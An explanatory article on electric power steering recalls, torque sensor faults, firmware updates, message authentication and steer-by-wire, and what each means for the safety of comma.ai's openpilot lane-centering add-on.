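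Several large recent recalls involve power steering motors that stop providing assistance. According to Daily Voice's *Dangerous Steering Problem Prompts Massive Recall Of 635K Hondas, Acuras* (2026), an error in Honda's steering software can shut off assistance, even while the car is traveling straight. The first report dates from November 2021, and Honda decided that the error was a safety risk on October 22, 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V582* (2025) describes an earlier Honda recall, in which a wrong software calibration could put the steering into a failsafe mode without assistance.

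Hardware can cause the same loss. In some 2023 Teslas, the steering unit's circuit board could become overstressed, and assistance could disappear when the car pulled away from a stop (Fortune, 2025). Water is the problem in Ram ProMaster vans. In March, NHTSA opened an investigation into an estimated 136,666 vans after owners reported failures, some of them mentioning water in the steering module's connectors (*ODI Resume*, 2026). By October, the resulting recall covered almost twice as many vans. The defect gives drivers no warning, according to *More than 265K Ram vehicles facing recall over steering defect, regulators say* (Mion, 2026).

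When the power steering motor stops, lane centering stops too, and the driver has to take over with much heavier steering. In the Explorer at 40 mph, the peak steering force rose from 4–7 pounds to 47–53 pounds.

Those figures come from turning at about 0.8 g, though, which is far harder than lane centering steers. If the force falls in proportion to lateral acceleration, a bend that needs 1.8 m/s² would take about 50 newtons (11 pounds) without assistance, plus some for friction. Most adults can manage that, and 50 newtons is also the most force that the UN rules let a driver-assistance system require for an override. A hands-free driver's main difficulty is therefore reacting in time, because a car that loses all its steering in such a bend reaches the lane line in about one second.

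UN Regulation 79 also limits steering effort after a failure. In the version that NHTSA attached to the Explorer tests, a passenger car may require up to 300 newtons to enter a turn with a 20-meter radius within four seconds. When the steering is working, the maximum is 150 newtons for a turn with a 12-meter radius. Both tests take place at 10 km/h. The failure test shows that a driver can turn the car without assistance, but it doesn't measure how well a driver copes with an unexpected failure on the highway.

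Duplicated hardware can reduce the loss of steering assistance when a part fails. Automotive IQ's *Electric power steering systems (EPS) have never been safer* describes a Bosch design in which a backup provides 50 percent of the assistance after the main system fails, and a Denso design with two complete drive units. The article argues that drivers can't realistically be expected to steer heavy SUVs and pickups without assistance after a total failure. An add-on can keep steering after a partial failure only if the remaining hardware still accepts its requests, and a manufacturer might reasonably reserve that hardware for the driver.

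NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes an investigation into loss of steering assistance in the 2017–18 Chrysler Pacifica, which openpilot supports. Owners say the steering sticks in gradual turns, with the wheel near the 11 o'clock or 1 o'clock position. When they push harder to return it to the center, the assistance suddenly comes back, and the car may turn too far.

Lane centering does much of its steering in gradual turns. If the steering stuck while a controller kept raising its request, the release could be more abrupt. On Toyotas, openpilot guards against a similar buildup by keeping the request within 350 units of the motor's actual torque. The investigation opened in September 2025 to look for the cause, and it isn't clear from the complaints whether any software was steering at the time.

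Two recalls concern steering that the driver did not request, and both problems start in the torque sensor. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V857* (2025), one of the two channels in a BMW X3's torque sensor can malfunction while the car is stationary. The diagnostic software may miss the fault, and the steering wheel may then move by itself. BMW first saw this at an assembly plant in August 2025 and by December knew of about 21 possible cases, all in stationary cars.

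NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-493* (2024) describes a fault in some Ford Mustangs that could occur on the road. During maintenance at the supplier's calibration station, someone connected wires the wrong way round, so the cars' backup torque sensors read left as right. This has no effect while the main sensor works, but if that sensor fails, the steering wheel may swing back and forth when the driver tries to turn it.

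A limit on steering requests wouldn't stop either fault, because it doesn't apply to the assistance the motor gives the driver. A false torque reading produces false assistance, which can move the wheel even when the software requests no steering.

A sensor fault that reversed the reported direction of the driver's push could also undermine a check in the add-on software. On Hyundais, openpilot reduces its steering request when torque readings from the car show the driver pushing against it. With the direction reversed, a rule of this kind would treat the driver's resistance as steering in the requested direction. The firmware and the add-on would rely on the same wrong reading, so the second check would add little protection.

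| Vehicles | Number covered | Effect | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Pilot, Acura TLX and MDX (2021–25) | 635,808 | Loss of assistance | 146 warranty claims, one injury |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y (2023) | 376,241 | Loss of assistance | 128 complaints |
| Chrysler Pacifica (2017–18), under investigation | About 287,000 | Loss, then a sudden return | 94 complaints |
| Ram ProMaster | More than 265,000 | Loss of assistance | 19 complaints when the investigation opened |
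| BMW X3 (2025–26) | 36,922 | Unwanted steering | About 21 possible cases |
| Ford Mustang (2022–23) | 30,735 | Unwanted steering | 2 possible warranty claims |

The Tesla complaints come from NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), and the number of Teslas from Quartz (2026).

In these six cases, loss of assistance affects about 1.6 million vehicles, and unwanted steering alone affects about 68,000. The sample is small and the complaint counts are not failure rates, but the pattern fits how engineers design these units, which is to shut the motor off when a fault is suspected. BMW and Ford knew of no crashes or injuries from their defects. The condition therefore holds for nearly every car at any given moment, but even a unit built for the most critical hazards can steer by itself when a diagnostic check misses a fault.

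Repairs also take time to reach every vehicle. In a separate recall for damaged steering gearboxes, Honda had repaired 1,491,474 of 1,693,199 vehicles by July 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V744* (2026). That is 88 percent after 20 months, with about 200,000 vehicles still lacking a recorded repair. A driver cannot tell from an add-on's list of supported models whether a particular car has been repaired.

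### The limit must stay as it was when developers tested it

Most of these repairs are software updates. Honda, Tesla, BMW and Ford together recalled about 1.08 million vehicles to update their steering software. BMW and Tesla can send their updates over the air, so a car's steering behavior can change without a visit to a dealer.

Manufacturers have good reasons to make these changes. Tesla's update dealt with voltage irregularities and stress on the circuit board, and Ford's corrected the reversed sensor. The recall reports from BMW and Ford describe the defect that the new software repairs but don't mention the limits on steering requests. Those limits may well be unchanged, but an add-on developer would have to test a car to find out.

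A manufacturer that changes the steering limits in its firmware has no duty to tell comma.ai, to test the new firmware with openpilot, or to keep an old limit because an add-on depends on it. The Toyota code, which relies on limits that openpilot's developers observed in two models, would be as vulnerable to such a change as the Honda code, which has no torque value of its own.

A tighter limit would make the car run wide in bends that it used to hold. This would be annoying and sometimes dangerous, but drivers would probably notice it soon. A looser limit could go unnoticed for much longer, because the car would steer as well as before, or better, until the network made a serious mistake. The time an error takes to move the car a given distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the acceleration, so doubling the maximum acceleration would shorten that time by 29 percent. In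 the 2019–21 Civic, a full-strength error would move the car a meter in 1.6 seconds instead of 2.2.

A repair can also bring a new problem. NHTSA opened an inquiry into "sticky steering" in Mazdas after 26 reports of sudden increases in steering effort. All 26 cars had already received a recall repair, and the agency linked the problem to at least two crashes, according to FOX 13's *Mazda under federal investigation for 'sticky steering' after recall*.

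Not all cars receive an update at once. Eighteen months after Ford began notifying Mustang owners, dealers had repaired 24,123 of the 30,735 cars, or 78 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V493* (2026). Cars of the same model and year can therefore run different steering software for a long time.

openpilot's automated tests would be unlikely to detect such a change. Replaying a recorded drive shows how new openpilot code responds to an old recording, and the steering unit in that recording still has its old firmware. New driving data would be more useful. comma.ai's recordings include the EPS firmware version, so its developers could compare how hard the car turns before and after an update. They could also have openpilot refuse to steer with a firmware version that nobody has tested. That would be the cautious choice, although owners would lose lane centering after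 every steering update until someone had checked it.

#### Message authentication

An update or a new model can also shut the add-on out completely by introducing message authentication. The stock system and the EPS then share a secret key, which the stock system uses to calculate a short code from the contents of each message and a value that changes every time. The EPS does the same calculation and ignores the message if the codes don't match. Because the value changes, the EPS won't accept an old message that is sent again.

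If steering requests must be authenticated with a secret key, the firmware can ignore a correctly formatted request from an add-on device that lacks the key. A checksum can't provide this protection, because any device that follows the message format can calculate it.

Carmakers have a strong safety argument for this check. It blocks openpilot, but it also blocks a criminal who has gained access to the car's network, and the EPS cannot distinguish a safe add-on from an unsafe one. The check disadvantages owners who want better lane centering than the carmaker sells, and add-on developers, who may be unable to support a whole generation of cars.

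The steering limits are still needed when messages are authenticated, because authentication proves only that an approved device sent the message. A wrong request from the carmaker's own software will also carry a valid authentication code.

Authentication might eventually weaken the limits. Once the EPS accepts requests only from the stock system, a carmaker could move more of the checking into that system and raise the limits in the EPS. There is no public evidence that any carmaker has done so, but developers whose add-on later gained access to such a car could not assume that the old limits still applied.

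An approved interface would be better for both sides. The carmaker would give an add-on its own key and publish the limits that apply to it. The carmaker could then revoke the key if the add-on proved unsafe, and the add-on's developers would know when a limit changed. But the carmaker would also become partly responsible for software it did not write, which is probably why carmakers don't offer add-on makers such an interface.

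### The driver must be able to overpower the motor

In a conventional car, the mechanical link guarantees that the driver's effort reaches the front wheels, but not that it is enough to overcome the steering motor. At full torque, a motor capable of 60 N·m would easily overpower the driver. The driver can overpower it only because the firmware limits the driver-assistance software to a small share of that torque.

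The protection depends on the physical link between the driver and the steering, which can fail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V524* (2026) describes BMWs in which the steering spindle may not be properly attached to the steering column. In rare cases, turning the steering wheel may not provide the necessary force. Limiting steering requests does not help a driver whose steering wheel is no longer firmly connected.

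Steer-by-wire removes the link on purpose. A sensor measures how far the driver turns the steering wheel, and a motor at the front axle turns the road wheels to match. A second motor, at the steering wheel, creates the resistance that the driver feels. In simplified form,

road-wheel angle = f(steering-wheel angle, steering request, speed)

where f is whatever rule the manufacturer has programmed. The driver's strength does not appear in it. Pulling twice as hard makes no difference unless the wheel turns further or the software treats the extra force as an override.

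Suppose the rule is to follow lane-centering requests until the software detects that the driver wants control. If the software misses the driver's input, the driver can turn the steering wheel all the way round while the car continues toward the next lane. A car could meet the UN limit of 50 newtons on override effort and still have this problem, because the motor at the steering wheel doesn't have to turn the tires, and a manufacturer could easily make it weak enough for anyone to overcome. A meaningful test would have to confirm that the front wheels followed the driver's hands.

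With software override, the manufacturer can make overriding light and consistent at every speed, and the driver doesn't have to overpower a strong motor through a steel shaft. But a programming error can take away the driver's control completely, whereas in a conventional car some mechanical control would remain.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* (2026), also known as ISO 19725, is the first edition of a standard for these systems. It sets five safety goals. The system must prevent:

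- steering by itself
- losing the ability to steer
- losing the resistance at the steering wheel
- blocking the steering wheel
- a mismatch between the steering wheel and the road wheels

The first, second and fourth goals are rated ASIL D, and loss of resistance is rated at least ASIL B. Comparing these ratings with the Volpe ratings for conventional power steering shows how much the mechanical link contributes to safety.

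| | Conventional power steering | Steer-by-wire under ISO 19725 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by itself | ASIL D | ASIL D |
| Electrical failure that ends the motor's help | ASIL B; the driver can still steer | ASIL D if the car can no longer steer |
| Possible response to a fault | Shut off assistance | Keep steering until the car has slowed to 10 km/h or less, with a warning |

A steer-by-wire car needs backup power and backup controls that a conventional car doesn't. If steering is lost completely, the car must brake itself to a stop, provided its brakes can still do so. ISO notes that drivers in this situation tend to turn the wheel further rather than brake immediately. This tendency fits poorly with openpilot's safety model, in which pressing the brake pedal is one of the two main ways to cancel wrong steering.

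The redundancy could help an add-on, since a unit that must keep working after a first fault is less likely to stop steering mid-bend. But the standard covers manual driving with the driver holding the wheel. It excludes automated steering and doesn't address the misuse of hands-free driving. It also describes its safety goals as a minimum set and leaves the full hazard analysis to the manufacturer.

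The ISO document sets no rule for deciding between the driver and a lane-centering request. An add-on would depend most on the part of the software that makes this decision. ISO adds that the industry has no experience yet with widespread use of steer-by-wire in mass-produced passenger cars. For openpilot to steer such a car with the protection it has on a conventional one, its developers would have to show by testing that the driver's steering always takes priority, including after a fault, and repeat those tests whenever the manufacturer changed the software.
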